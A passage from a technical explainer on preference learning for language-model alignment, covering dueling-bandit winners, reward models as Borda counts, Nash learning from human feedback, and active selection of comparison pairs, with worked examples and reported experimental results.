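They also give an example of how many more queries a learner can need when it doesn't assume a Condorcet winner. Option 1 beats options 2, 3 and 4 with probability 0.6 each, and those three beat one another in a cycle with probability 0.9. A learner that assumes a Condorcet winner only has to show that options 2, 3 and 4 each lose to something, which takes about 28 queries by the single-pair formula. A Copeland learner also has to check that option 1 wins most of its contests, and even the shortest such proof takes about 310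 queries.

In the worst case, finding a Copeland winner takes a number of queries proportional to *K*²/*g*². *Identifying Copeland Winners in Dueling Bandits with Indifferences* (Bengs, Haddenhorst and Hüllermeier, 2023) proves this for matrices in which the best option beats only about half of the others. The paper's algorithm nearly matches this lower bound. If preferences are transitive, a refined version needs only about *K* log *K* queries for a fixed gap.

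Bengs and colleagues let raters answer that they have no preference. An option earns half a point against an opponent if "no preference" is the most common answer. This can save many queries on close pairs, but not if the form forces raters to choose. Suppose 30% of raters prefer A, 25% prefer B and 45% have no preference. Splitting the undecided answers equally gives A 52.5%. Confirming such a narrow lead takes about 2,400 queries, while confirming that "no preference" is more common than "A" takes fewer than 300.

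Dudík and colleagues accept an approximate von Neumann winner, a lottery over the options that wins at least 1/2 − *ε*/2 of the time against every option. They find it by running two copies of a bandit algorithm against each other. Each copy picks an option, a rater chooses between the two, and both copies learn from the result. With *K* options, the average of one copy's strategies over time reaches this guarantee after about *K*/*ε*² queries, ignoring constants and logarithms. Querying random pairs takes about *K*²/*ε*². For 100 options and *ε* = 0.1, the bandit method needs about 10,000 queries and random pairs need about 1,000,000.

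Neither formula contains a gap, because misjudging a nearly even pair barely affects how often the lottery wins. Narrower guarantees from noisy matrix games don't necessarily carry over. The Condorcet search used a bound from Maiti and colleagues that applies only to games whose solution is a single option, so it doesn't cover a cycle.

### Duplicates, narrow margins and unpopular draws

Duplicates on the list can change the Borda winner. If we add five exact copies of A to the first cycle, making six in all, C's score rises to 0.53 because C beats A, while B's falls to 0.51. C had the lowest score before and now wins, although no rater has changed their mind.

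Copeland winners are even more sensitive to duplicates. One extra copy of A breaks the three-way tie in C's favour, because C then has two victories. The von Neumann lottery can instead divide A's 73% among the copies. This matters for language models, which can easily produce a dozen paraphrases of one answer. However, Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that the lottery's protection covers only exact copies. A near-copy can still change the lottery, however small the difference.

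Since the Copeland rule ignores margins, a small change in opinion can have a large effect on its result. If A's support against C falls from 55% to 49% in the matrix where A is the Condorcet winner, A goes from outright Copeland winner to one of three tied options. The Borda ranking stays the same, and the lottery still gives A 88% of the weight.

The lottery splits the remaining 12% oddly. It draws C about one time in ten and B only one time in fifty, although 95% of raters prefer B to C. It includes C because C narrowly beats A, and the lottery has to guard against every possible opponent. That reason is unlikely to satisfy a user who gets C as an answer. The lottery makes more sense for a chatbot that answers the same question many times than for a hospital that has to buy one system.

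### Reward models as Borda counts

A reward model's scores can't form a cycle, so the model has to get at least one pair in a cycle wrong. Fitting the Bradley-Terry model to the first cycle, with equal numbers of queries on each pair, gives scores of 0.91 for B, 0.35 for A and 0 for C.

| | Raters | Fitted model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A preferred to B | 0.55 | 0.36 |
| B preferred to C | 0.90 | 0.71 |
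| C preferred to A | 0.60 | 0.41 |

The model predicts the wrong favourite in two of the three contests, but its average prediction for each option exactly matches that option's Borda score. For example, A's predicted chances are 0.36 against B and 0.59 against C, which average to its Borda score of 0.475.

This is no coincidence. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove that ordinary reward learning ranks responses by their Borda scores. The reason is that, at the best fit, the predicted and actual victories of each response *i* must add up to the same total:

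Σ 1 / (1 + exp(−(*s*(*i*) − *s*(*j*)))) = Σ *p*(*i*, *j*).

The left side increases with response *i*'s score *s*(*i*), so a response with a higher Borda score, on the right, must also have a higher reward. The proof assumes unlimited data, random pairs and a model free to give every response its own score. It doesn't assume that raters agree, or that any Bradley-Terry model describes them correctly.

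*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which five people choose a colour. Three rank blue first, red second and green third, while the other two rank red first, green second and blue third. A majority ranks blue first, but when each person compares every pair of colours, red wins seven comparisons, blue six and green two, so a reward model trained on these comparisons favours red. Without green, which everyone ranks below red, it would favour blue.

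Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that such a count also rewards dishonest answers. If two of the three people who like blue best falsely said they preferred green to red, red would drop to five victories and blue would win.

If raters follow a Bradley-Terry model, the choice of pairs affects only how precisely the reward model learns the scores. If they don't, it can also change which response ranks first. In the cycle, if the developers ask about B and C less than about a fifth as often as about each of the other pairs, the fitted model ranks C first, even though C has the lowest Borda score. A method that favours evenly split pairs would tend to ask about B and C less often, since that pair is the most one-sided of the three.

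The winner also depends on how developers process the answers. Halpern and colleagues note that many projects show each pair to several people and keep only the majority's choice. With enough people per pair, this turns the Borda count into a Copeland count. In the matrix where A is the Condorcet winner but B has the highest Borda score, keeping only majority choices would move A into first place with about 19 raters per pair. Five would be too few, because a majority of five picks A over B only 59% of the time.

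Real reward models also depart from the theorem because the same parameters determine the scores of many responses. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that a linear reward model can rank one response above another even if every rater prefers the second, which a true Borda count would never do.

To test the effect of mixing standards, Siththaranjan and colleagues trained a reward model on a dataset in which some raters had chosen the more helpful response and others the less harmful one. The model's input didn't include which instructions a rater had followed. On pairs of responses to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers, the model scored the harmful response higher in 25% of cases, compared with 4% for a model trained only on the harmlessness data.

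To fix this, they predict a range of scores for each response and judge the response by the low end. The best version reduced the figure from 25% to 13%, but accuracy on ordinary helpfulness comparisons fell from 68% to 66%.

A different voting rule can't solve every problem of this kind. In another example from Siththaranjan and colleagues, a chatbot advises students on college admissions. Most users come from well-off families and would rather not read about a grant for low-income students, while a minority badly need the information. With only two possible responses, the Borda, Copeland and von Neumann winners are all the response the majority prefers, because a comparison doesn't record how much the choice matters to the rater.

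Halpern and colleagues describe results showing that, under certain assumptions, asking each rater for two comparisons instead of one reveals how different types of rater are distributed in the population. With only one comparison per person, an indifferent population can't be distinguished from a deeply divided one. For a fixed number of queries, this is a reason to ask fewer people more questions each.

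### Nash learning from human feedback

Developers can also train a language model to behave like a von Neumann winner. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, replace the reward model with a preference model, which reads two responses together and predicts the probability that a rater prefers the first. Unlike a reward model, it can represent a cycle. The aim is to find a language model π that does as well as possible against its strongest opponent π′:

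max over π of min over π′ of *P*(π preferred to π′).

For a single prompt with a fixed list of responses, the solution is exactly the von Neumann lottery. A language model already samples its responses from a distribution, so it can implement the lottery without extra components.

Munos and colleagues' algorithm, Nash-MD, trains the model in repeated rounds:

1. The current model writes a response to a prompt.
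2. A blend of the current model and the original model writes another.
3. The preference model estimates how likely a rater is to prefer the first response.
4. Training makes responses that do well in these contests more likely, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model.

In a simplified setting with a fixed list of responses, the distance to the solution provably shrinks in proportion to one over the number of rounds. These rounds involve no human raters, because the human comparisons are used beforehand to train the preference model.

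Munos and colleagues expect a preference model to depend less than a reward model on which pairs the raters saw. The probability that people prefer B to C is the same however often raters compare them, whereas a reward score is always relative to the other responses in the data. This holds for a perfect preference model, but a real one will be unreliable on kinds of pairs it has rarely seen. It also has more to learn. For 100 responses, there are 4,950 pairwise probabilities, while a reward model has only 99 independent differences in score to learn.

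Munos and colleagues tested the method on summaries of Reddit posts, with a large language model as the judge. The best version beat a model trained by standard RLHF in about 60% of comparisons. They say the experiment wasn't meant to show that either method is better, because the two relied on different learned models of preference. The result also doesn't show what human readers would have preferred.

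*Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment* (2024) also takes the von Neumann winner as its training target. Maura-Rivero and colleagues proved the link between Nash learning and maximal lotteries in 2025. In small controlled experiments, their models followed the majority's preference and handled cycles and irrelevant options better than standard RLHF did.

The strongest theoretical argument for Nash learning concerns how satisfied people are with the result. Halpern and colleagues assume that each rater assigns every response a private value between 0 and 1 and answers according to a Bradley-Terry model, where *η* measures how sharply a difference in value affects the answers. They ask how many times higher average satisfaction could have been, in the worst case, if the developers had known everyone's values.

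For large *η*, that factor is at least about *η* for standard reward learning and may be as high as order *η*². For the von Neumann lottery, it is at most about *η*/2, and no method that gets one comparison from each rater can do better. These bounds are for the worst case, so they don't show how large the difference would be for a typical group of raters.

In practice, the penalty for moving away from the original model keeps training from reaching the lottery. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) identifies the solution of this penalised game as a quantal response equilibrium, in which better responses are more likely but weaker ones still have some probability. Halpern and colleagues report that the guarantee on satisfaction still holds under the penalty when the trained model is compared with models that stay equally close to the original.

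## Asking about the pairs the reward model is least sure of

Developers who train a reward model can usually generate far more pairs of responses than raters can compare. One way to choose is to ask raters about the pairs the model is least sure of. The argument is that the model learns almost nothing from an answer it can already predict, yet that answer costs as much to collect as any other.

Bradley-Terry training shows why. After each answer, training shifts the two scores in proportion to the difference between the answer and the model's prediction. If the model gave the first response a 95% chance and the rater picks it, that difference is 0.05. If the model predicted an even split, it is 0.5, or ten times as large. (In the first case the rater might pick the other response, which would cause a large shift, but if the model is right this happens only one time in 20.)

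A large shift isn't always progress, though, since it may reflect only rater noise. Developers therefore need a measure of model uncertainty alone.

### Two kinds of 50–50

An ensemble, a set of reward models that differ in their training data or starting values, can provide such a measure. Suppose an ensemble has two models, and each predicts the probability that a rater will prefer the first response.

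| Members' predictions | Average | Entropy of the average (bits) | Variance | Mutual information (bits) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.9 and 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.47 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 and 0.9 | 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.16 | 0.53 |

In the last row, at least one member must be wrong, and the rater's answer helps show which. If we trust both equally at first and the rater prefers the first response, Bayes' rule raises the weight on the member that predicted 0.9 from 50% to 90%. The combined prediction then rises from 0.5 to 0.82. In the middle row, the members agree the pair is close, so neither answer would change the weights or the prediction.

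Entropy measures how unpredictable an answer is:

*H*(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*).

Entropy is highest, at 1 bit, when *p* is one half. Entropy sampling selects the pair whose average prediction has the highest entropy, so it can't distinguish the last two rows. A single reward model has the same problem, because it provides only one prediction for each pair.

Mutual information subtracts the part of the entropy that would remain even if we knew which member was right:

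mutual information = *H*(average of *p*) − average of *H*(*p*).

For the last row this is 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits, and for the middle row it is 1 − 1 = 0. Variance separates the two cases in a similar way. If *m* is the average prediction, then

*m*(1 − *m*) = average of *p*(1 − *p*) + variance of *p*.

The left side is the total uncertainty about the answer. The first term on the right is the rater noise the members predict, and the second is their disagreement. When the two members predict 0.1 and 0.9, the total is 0.25, which splits into 0.09 + 0.16. When they both predict 0.5, the total is still 0.25, but it splits into 0.25 + 0.

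Variance and mutual information can still rank pairs differently. Predictions of 0.01 and 0.11 have the same variance as predictions of 0.45 and 0.55, but about five times the mutual information, because a rater's answer does more to distinguish a nearly impossible outcome from an unlikely one than to distinguish two nearly even chances.

Choosing pairs by variance also favours close pairs. If the members' estimates of the score difference have a small variance *v*, then the variance of their predicted probabilities is about *p*²(1 − *p*)²*v*, while the mutual information is proportional to *p*(1 − *p*)*v*. For the same *v*, a pair with *p* near 0.5 has almost eight times the variance of a pair with *p* near 0.9, and about three times the mutual information. *S-EPOA* (2024) proves an approximate version of this for comparisons of robot behaviour. If every member estimates the value of two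 segments with the same amount of noise, the members' predictions vary more as the segments get closer in value.

Strong disagreement is uncommon in practice. *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* (2026) measured the variance of a five-member ensemble on 37,614 pairs from UltraFeedback, a public dataset of chatbot responses. Only 8.93% of the pairs had a variance above 0.02, or a standard deviation above about 14 percentage points. The 99th-percentile variance was about 15 times the median. If disagreement is a good guide to what the model has yet to learn, most randomly chosen pairs would not be among the most useful to ask raters about.

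Disagreement among the ensemble's members was also related to error in that study. The average variance was 0.0100 on pairs where the ensemble's choice differed from that of a synthetic oracle, an automated stand-in for a rater, and 0.0057 where the choices matched. Close pairs may explain part of this difference, since they tend to have high variance and are also easy to get wrong. If all the members make the same mistake with the same confidence, both the variance and the mutual information are zero, so neither measure would select that pair.

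### Information that doesn't improve the result

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) used ensemble disagreement to choose comparisons while training agents on Atari games and simulated robotics tasks. Raters compared two video clips, each one to two seconds long, and took three to five seconds per answer on average. Each member of the ensemble was trained on its own random resample of the answers. The algorithm generated many candidate pairs and sent raters the ones with the highest variance in the members' predictions.

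The agents learned successfully with feedback on less than 1% of their interactions, but it is unclear how much the choice of queries helped. When the researchers tested their method by removing parts of it, choosing queries by variance turned out to make performance worse on some tasks. They called the variance method a crude approximation and said that, ideally, they would choose queries by the expected value of the information.

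One possible explanation is that choosing queries to improve the reward model's overall quality doesn't necessarily improve the agent's performance, as Hu, Li and colleagues (2024) found in *Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*. For example, an agent that has learned to walk may gain little from a more accurate ranking of ways to fall.

Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Exploration for LLMs*, found a similar problem with language models. For each prompt, Google's Gemini Nano model wrote 100 responses, and an algorithm chose two of them to compare. A larger reward model played the part of the rater. The team compared several ways of choosing the pair:

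- Passive exploration takes two random responses.
- Boltzmann exploration favours responses with high predicted scores and uses no measure of uncertainty.
- Infomax takes the pair with the highest variance across a ten-member ensemble.
- Double Thompson sampling draws a random member and takes the response it scores highest, then does the same with another draw until it has two different responses.

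Infomax did very well early on but later fell far behind double Thompson sampling. Dwaracherla and colleagues suggest that infomax selects comparisons for the information they provide, whether or not it helps to find good responses. It may use queries to measure exactly how bad a response is when earlier answers have already ruled that response out. Double Thompson sampling only compares responses that at least one member scores highest. It needed about a tenth as many queries to match what passive exploration achieved with 30,000.

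Double Thompson sampling also did better than Boltzmann exploration, which had no uncertainty estimates. In one case, the simulated rater preferred one response to another 57.5% of the time, but both methods' reward models at some point predicted the opposite preference. The confidence interval from double Thompson sampling's ensemble still included the right answer, and after 40,000 queries the method had corrected its prediction, while Boltzmann exploration had not.

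The team also tested whether the ensemble's uncertainty was informative. The ensemble predicted single answers about as well as an ordinary reward model, but it was much better at predicting several answers jointly. The two-member example shows why a joint test is useful. The average prediction for a single answer is 0.5 whether the members predict 0.1 and 0.9 or both predict 0.5. But if one member is right in the 0.1/0.9 case and we don't know which, two raters will agree 82% of the time, compared with 50% if both members are right to predict 0.5.

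### Fewer than 20,000 labels in place of 200,000

The largest reported saving comes from Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, at Google DeepMind. They started with a version of Gemma, Google's family of smaller language models, with nine billion parameters. Their algorithm works through 200,000 training prompts in batches of 64:

1. For each prompt, the current language model writes sixteen responses, which form 120 possible pairs.
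2. Each of 100 ensemble members predicts the probability that a rater would prefer the first response in each pair.
3. The algorithm selects the pair with the highest variance in these predictions and asks for one comparison.
4. It updates the reward model and all 100 members on the batch of 64 answers.
5. It then updates the language model, using the new reward model, and moves on to the next batch.

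Training 100 complete reward models would take far too much computation, so the members share one large network and differ only in small networks attached to its output. Each member has one part that the algorithm trains and another with random values that never change. The random parts make the members differ from the start, and training reduces their disagreement where there are answers to learn from. The small networks increase the total number of parameters by less than 5%.

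Asghari and colleagues illustrate what the algorithm selects with an example. The prompt asks whether a comment on drinking water is positive or negative. The pair of responses with the lowest variance was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment." The pair with the highest variance was "positive" and "Neutral." Choosing two responses at random could easily waste a query on a pair like the first. Part of the algorithm's benefit may therefore come from avoiding near-duplicates, which a much simpler rule could also do.

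With fewer than 20,000 answers, the algorithm performed as well as standard offline training did with 200,000. Performance here means how often the trained model's responses beat the original model's on 1,000 new prompts. However, a comparison of the four algorithms in the experiment shows that several changes contributed to this tenfold reduction.

| Algorithm | Model that writes the responses | Pair shown to the rater |
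| --- | --- | --- |
| Offline | Original model | Two random responses |
| Periodic | Model retrained every 25,600 answers | Two random responses |
| Online | Model updated every 64 answers | Random two of sixteen |
| Information-directed | Model updated every 64 answers | Highest-variance pair of sixteen |

The difference between the offline and online algorithms reflects both the benefit of online learning, in which raters compare responses from a model that keeps improving, and some changes to the training itself. Earlier online algorithms tended to collapse after a number of batches. Asghari and colleagues prevented this by adding a small positive constant, the "affirmative nudge", to every training signal. The online algorithms also learn from the highest- and lowest-scoring of the sixteen responses without asking a rater about them.

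The difference between the last two algorithms is the best measure of what query choice adds. Their reward models also differ slightly, but the more complex design didn't help the other algorithms when the team tried it on them. The tenfold saving comes from both online learning and query choice. Asghari and colleagues plot a curve for each algorithm and call both gains enormous, but they don't give a separate number for either.

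The highest-variance rule worked well here even though it is essentially infomax, which fell behind in the 2024 experiment. Online learning may be part of the reason. In 2024, the candidates always came from the same unimproved model, so many of them were poor. In 2026, they came from the current model, so even a rule that ignores quality would mostly compare responses worth knowing about.

Asghari and colleagues also project a 1,000-fold saving, with one million answers doing the work of a billion. This is an extrapolation. They fitted each algorithm's win rate after *n* answers with the curve

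*w*(*n*) = 1 − 0.5 (*n*/*a*)^(−*b*),

where *a* and *b* are constants estimated separately for each algorithm. For offline training, the projection extends the curve to 5,000 times the 200,000 answers in the experiment. The result depends heavily on *b*, which determines how fast the remaining losses shrink. Going from a tenfold saving at 20,000 answers to a 1,000-fold saving at a million requires *b* to be about 2.2 times as large for the new algorithm as for offline training. If it were only 1.5 times as large, the saving at a million answers would be about 70-fold.

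In this experiment, a reward model took the place of human raters. It was based on Gemini 1.5 Pro, and Google had trained it on real human feedback. It scored the two responses in each pair and chose between them at random, with probabilities given by the Bradley-Terry formula. It was much larger than the model in training, so its preferences were not trivial to learn. But those preferences never formed cycles, and the noise in its choices followed exactly the formula that the learner assumed. The same reward model also judged the final results, so whatever it preferred counted as better. Human raters can be consistently wrong about a pair, and the experiment can't show how the algorithm would perform when they are.

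### A threshold for asking

A developer can also take pairs as they come and decide for each one whether to ask a rater. Ji, He and Gu (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Active Queries*, prove a limit on how many queries this takes when the reward is a weighted sum of *d* known features. Let *x* be the difference in features between two responses. The uncertainty about the pair is

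*u*(*x*) = √(*x*ᵀ *S*⁻¹ *x*),

where the matrix *S* records which feature differences raters have already compared and how often. (It starts as a small multiple of the identity matrix, and each query adds *xx*ᵀ.) The algorithm asks a rater only if *u*(*x*) is above a threshold.

With a single feature, and pairs whose responses always differ by 1 in that feature, *n* queries reduce the uncertainty to about 1/√*n*. With a threshold of 0.1, the algorithm therefore stops asking after about 100 queries, however many more pairs arrive. With *d* features, it needs enough queries to cover every direction in which two responses can differ.

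Ji and colleagues set the threshold at roughly Δ/√*d*, where Δ is the smallest difference in reward between a best response and any response that is worse. Each of the *d* directions then needs about *d*/Δ² queries, which gives a total on the order of

*d*²/Δ²,

ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. The total doesn't depend on the number of prompts or possible responses.

For 10 features and Δ = 0.1, the formula gives 10,000 queries. For 2,000 features, roughly the size of a small language model's internal representation, it gives 400 million, so the bound isn't useful for setting a practical budget. Setting the algorithm's threshold also requires knowing Δ beforehand, although Ji and colleagues suggest trying several values.

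For language models, Ji and colleagues use a different rule in a practical method called ADPO. It builds on direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. ADPO collects a human label if the predicted rewards of the two responses are close. Otherwise, it uses the model's own prediction as the label. They acknowledge that their theory doesn't cover this version. ADPO also brings back the problem with entropy sampling, because a small difference in predicted reward can mean either that the model has too little data to tell which response is better or that the two are about equally good.

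In a test on pre-labelled data, ADPO used 16,000 labels, compared with 62,000 for DPO. ADPO averaged 65.9 on three benchmarks and DPO averaged 62.8, with most of the improvement coming from TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods. ADPO scored slightly lower than DPO (7.20 against 7.41) on MT-Bench, which uses GPT-4 to grade conversations.

The model's own labels, about 76% of which matched the dataset, account for almost all of the improvement in the benchmark average. Without them, the method scored 62.9, almost the same as DPO, using 34,000 labels, a little over half as many as DPO. But 34,000 randomly chosen pairs might have done just as well, as random pairs do in some other experiments, because ordinary DPO's scores had almost stopped improving after 15,000 to 30,000 labels, depending on the benchmark.

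In *Active Human Feedback Collection via Neural Contextual Dueling Bandits*, Verma, Lin and colleagues (2025) extend the theory to rewards that aren't a weighted sum of known features. Their algorithm picks the prompt with the most uncertain pair of responses, then compares the response it currently predicts to be best with a promising alternative. They prove an upper bound on the algorithm's largest shortfall on any prompt. The bound shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of queries, so halving it takes about four times as many queries.

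They also cite a proof that choosing prompts uniformly at random can leave a shortfall that doesn't shrink. This is a strong theoretical argument for active selection, but the proof concerns performance on the worst prompt, not the average. A rare kind of prompt may hardly ever appear in a random sample and still have little effect on average performance.

### Uncertain about how much, or about which

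The threshold rule of Ji and colleagues ignores what the model predicts, so it may select a pair because the size of the preference is uncertain, even when there is little doubt about which response raters prefer. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (Zhao and Jun, 2026) makes this criticism of two standard objectives from experimental design. G-optimal design minimises the largest uncertainty about any pair, and D-optimal design minimises the overall uncertainty about the model's parameters. Both depend on how wide a confidence interval is, but not on where it lies.

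Suppose the interval for one pair's score difference runs from 1 to 5, and another pair's runs from −0.5 to 1. The first interval is much wider, but it lies entirely above zero, so the first response is almost certainly better. The second interval includes zero, so either response could be better. If the aim is to predict which response raters prefer, raters should compare the second pair next.

Zhao and Jun's simpler algorithm asks about the pair with the most "remaining uncertainty":

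remaining uncertainty = half the width of the interval − |estimated score difference|.

This is −1 for the first pair and 0.5 for the second. If two pairs both have an estimate of zero, meaning a 50–50 prediction, the formula ranks the one with the wider interval first because its estimate is less certain.

Zhao and Jun's rule can need far fewer queries than G-optimal design. Take 100 pairs with no features in common, so that an answer about one gives no information about the others. The score difference is 1 for 99 of them and 0.1 for the last. G-optimal design spreads its queries almost evenly, so every pair gets about as many as the hardest one needs. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the total is 100/0.1², or 10,000 queries. Zhao and Jun's rule stops asking about the easy pairs once it has settled them, so it needs about 100 + 1/0.1², or 200.

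They also design a more complex algorithm with a guarantee that adapts to the problem. The main term in its number of queries is proportional to

*ρ* = min over allocations of max over pairs of (variance of the estimated score difference) / (true score difference)²,

where an allocation is the share of queries that each pair receives, and the variance is per query. The bound of Ji and colleagues depends on the problem only through the number of features and the smallest difference in reward. This one is also lower when most pairs have a clear favourite or when the answers to some pairs help to settle others.

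No reliable algorithm can do much better than *ρ* if score differences are moderate. Apart from fixed constants and logarithmic factors, the guarantee's main term is at most about 1.2 times Zhao and Jun's lower bound when no score difference exceeds 2, and about 19 times when differences go up to 5. The guarantee also has other terms, and the algorithm needs some advance knowledge of how one-sided the preferences are. The proof requires data that the algorithm didn't choose in response to earlier answers, so the algorithm repeats all its main-stage queries at the end, which few people with a limited budget would do.

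The guarantee covers predicting the favourite in every pair in the pool, including the close pairs that take the most queries. For training a language model, some errors on the close pairs may be acceptable, and the sorting method of Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues allows them.

Zhao and Jun tested the simpler rule on Anthropic's dataset of human judgments about helpful and harmless responses. They trained only the last layer of a reward model and chose pairs in batches of 50. Averaged over 50 runs, the model predicted held-out preferences more accurately with their rule than with random selection or any of four other active methods. D-optimal design did well early but then improved little. Choosing the pairs with the smallest predicted score difference started slowly but nearly caught up.

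They also used the trained reward models to pick the best of eight responses to each of 1,000 prompts, and two larger reward models judged the choices. The results favoured their rule over all five alternatives, but the advantage over D-optimal design was smaller, and some of the confidence intervals included zero.

In a synthetic test with 100 pairs and 15 features, 40 of the pairs were close, and these all differed along the same direction. Choosing the pairs with the smallest predicted difference sent most of the queries to these 40 and revealed little about the other directions. Many of the easy pairs therefore remained uncertain, and after 20,000 labels this method was well behind all the others, including random selection.

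### When close pairs are the right choice

Choosing close pairs can work much better for ranking a fixed list. Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos (2025), in *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment*, simulated 100 items with hidden scores and noisy comparisons. They adapted the Swiss tournament, a chess format that pairs players with similar running scores in each round. Their best method, Swiss InfoGain, picks pairs with a high value of *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the predicted chance that the first item wins.

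Swiss InfoGain used fewer than 2,500 comparisons on average. A Bradley-Terry model fitted to random pairs needed more than 17,500, or about seven times as many, to estimate the hidden scores better than Swiss InfoGain did. The baseline may have been weak, since the published procedure fits the Bradley-Terry scores with only 20 small training steps. Swiss InfoGain also needs each round's answers before it can choose the next pairs, whereas random pairs can all be sent to raters at once.

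Despite its name, the method calculates *p*(1 − *p*) rather than information gain. Like entropy, *p*(1 − *p*) measures how unpredictable an answer is. Information gain is roughly proportional to *p*(1 − *p*)*v*, where *v* is the uncertainty about the score difference. In a tournament, every item has played about the same number of matches, so *v* is similar for most pairs and leaving it out changes little. But a reward model may have seen thousands of responses like those in one pair and none like those in another, and then *v* can matter more than how close the two scores are.

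## Asking about random pairs or clearly different ones

Choosing pairs by uncertainty takes computing time and requires a trustworthy measure of uncertainty. Sceptics argue that simpler rules often work as well or better, such as showing raters random pairs or pairs in which one response is clearly better than the other.

Random pairs take almost no effort to choose, and they cover each kind of prompt about as often as it occurs. A rule that picks uncertain pairs may instead fill a batch with outliers that the model can't learn, or with near-duplicates, since pairs that resemble an uncertain pair tend to be uncertain too.

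A random sample also lets us estimate a reward model's overall accuracy. Suppose 10% of pairs are hard, and the model predicts the rater's choice on 55% of the hard pairs and 95% of the easy ones. Its overall accuracy is 91%. If an active rule selects hard pairs half of the time, the model's accuracy on the selected pairs is 75%. Reweighting the answers can correct this, but only if every pair had a known, nonzero chance of selection. A rule that always takes the most uncertain pair gives most pairs no chance of selection.

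### The case for clear differences

Raters rarely pick the wrong response when the two differ greatly in quality. This matters most for DPO, because the language model learns from the compared pairs themselves. DPO gives each response *y* an implicit reward,

*r*(*y*) = *β* ln(π(*y*)/π₀(*y*)),

where π(*y*) is the probability that the model in training writes the response, π₀(*y*) is the original model's probability, and *β* is a constant. After each answer, training makes the chosen response more likely and the rejected one less likely, with a weight of

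1 / (1 + exp(*r*(chosen) − *r*(rejected))).

At the start, the two models are identical, so every implicit reward is zero and every answer has a weight of 0.5. If raters choose the better response 90% of the time, the average push towards it is 0.5 × 0.9 − 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.4. If they choose it 55% of the time, the average push is 0.05, an eighth as much. In general, the average push at the start equals the gap *g*.

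This is consistent with the earlier result that answers on close pairs carry more information. That result is about how precisely a reward model can estimate scores when rater noise follows the Bradley-Terry formula, while the average push measures how far a few answers move a language model in the right direction.

Several experiments found that training works better on pairs with a large difference in quality. *Reverse Preference Optimization for Complex Instruction Following* (2025) compared three training sets of 5,000 pairs each, with score gaps of one point, two points, and at least three points between the two responses. Models trained on the widest gaps did best. The researchers' explanation is that a wide gap makes the AI judge's occasional errors less likely to reverse the order of the responses. For image generation, *Towards Self-Improvement of Diffusion Models via Group Preference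 Optimization* (2025) made four images per prompt, which form six pairs. Training on only the pair with the largest score difference was faster and gave better results than training on all six, and training on the pair with the smallest difference gave the worst results.

A less extreme pair can work better than the most extreme one. *Finding the Sweet Spot* (2025) generated 200 responses per prompt and found that pairing a response about two standard deviations above the average score with one two below it usually worked better than pairing the highest with the lowest. For one Llama model, the win rate was about three percentage points higher. *AIR* (2025) favours moderate differences between two good responses. For the same difference in score, a pair rated 9 and 7 was more useful than one rated 3 and 1.

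One explanation, from *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025), is that the quality of the chosen responses limits what DPO can learn, and that making the rejected response worse adds little once the two differ enough.

*Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (2025) recommends pairs with a small gap instead, but it measures the gap in implicit rewards. A small implicit gap may only mean that the language model hasn't yet learned to favour the better response, in which case the training weight is still large. The rule can therefore select pairs that differ clearly in quality.

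To use any rule based on quality, a developer has to know which pairs differ clearly before asking a rater. The developer can find out by scoring every response with an AI judge or by predicting the scores.

### Thirty models and one AI judge

*ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) compared both approaches with random pairs and with uncertainty rules. Thirty open models from 12 families responded to each of about 60,000 prompts. The models ranged from 0.5 billion to 671 billion parameters, so response quality varied widely.

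For most of the rules, the procedure for each batch of 64 prompts was as follows:

1. An ensemble of 20 small networks, attached to one frozen language model, predicts the quality of every response and the uncertainty of each prediction.
2. A selection rule picks two of the 30 responses.
3. An AI judge scores both from 1 to 5 on truthfulness, honesty, helpfulness and instruction following, and the response with the higher average becomes the preferred one.
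4. The ensemble learns from the new answers.

The team then used the collected pairs to train an eight-billion-parameter language model with DPO and, separately, a new reward model. They compared these selection rules:

- Random takes any two responses.
- Best of four has the judge score four random responses, and pairs the best with one of the other three.
- InfoMax takes the pair whose preference probability has the widest confidence interval.
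- Double Thompson sampling (DTS) takes two responses that could each plausibly be the best.
- Double reversed Thompson sampling (DRTS) takes one response that could plausibly be the best and one that could plausibly be the worst.
- DeltaUCB takes the pair with the highest optimistic estimate of one response's chance of winning.
- MaxMin has the judge score all 30 responses, and pairs the highest with the lowest.
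- DeltaQwen always pairs a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model with a 0.6-billion one and assumes that the larger model's response is better, without asking the judge.

The table shows the average scores of the responses in each set of pairs and how much training on those pairs improved each model. Before this training, the language model averaged 0.506 on four benchmarks, and the reward model scored 0.290 on RewardBench 2, a standard test of reward models.

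| Rule | Preferred response | Rejected response | Language-model gain | Reward-model gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random | 4.52 | 3.56 | +0.046 | +0.278 |
| Best of four | 4.75 | 3.81 | +0.036 | +0.287 |
| InfoMax | 3.67 | 3.16 | +0.016 | +0.297 |
| DTS | 4.86 | 4.58 | +0.023 | +0.224 |
| DRTS | 4.75 | 1.97 | +0.127 | +0.312 |
| DeltaUCB | 4.71 | 2.11 | +0.120 | +0.339 |
| MaxMin | 4.93 | 1.61 | +0.111 | +0.318 |
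| DeltaQwen | 4.55 | 2.92 | +0.137 | +0.100 |

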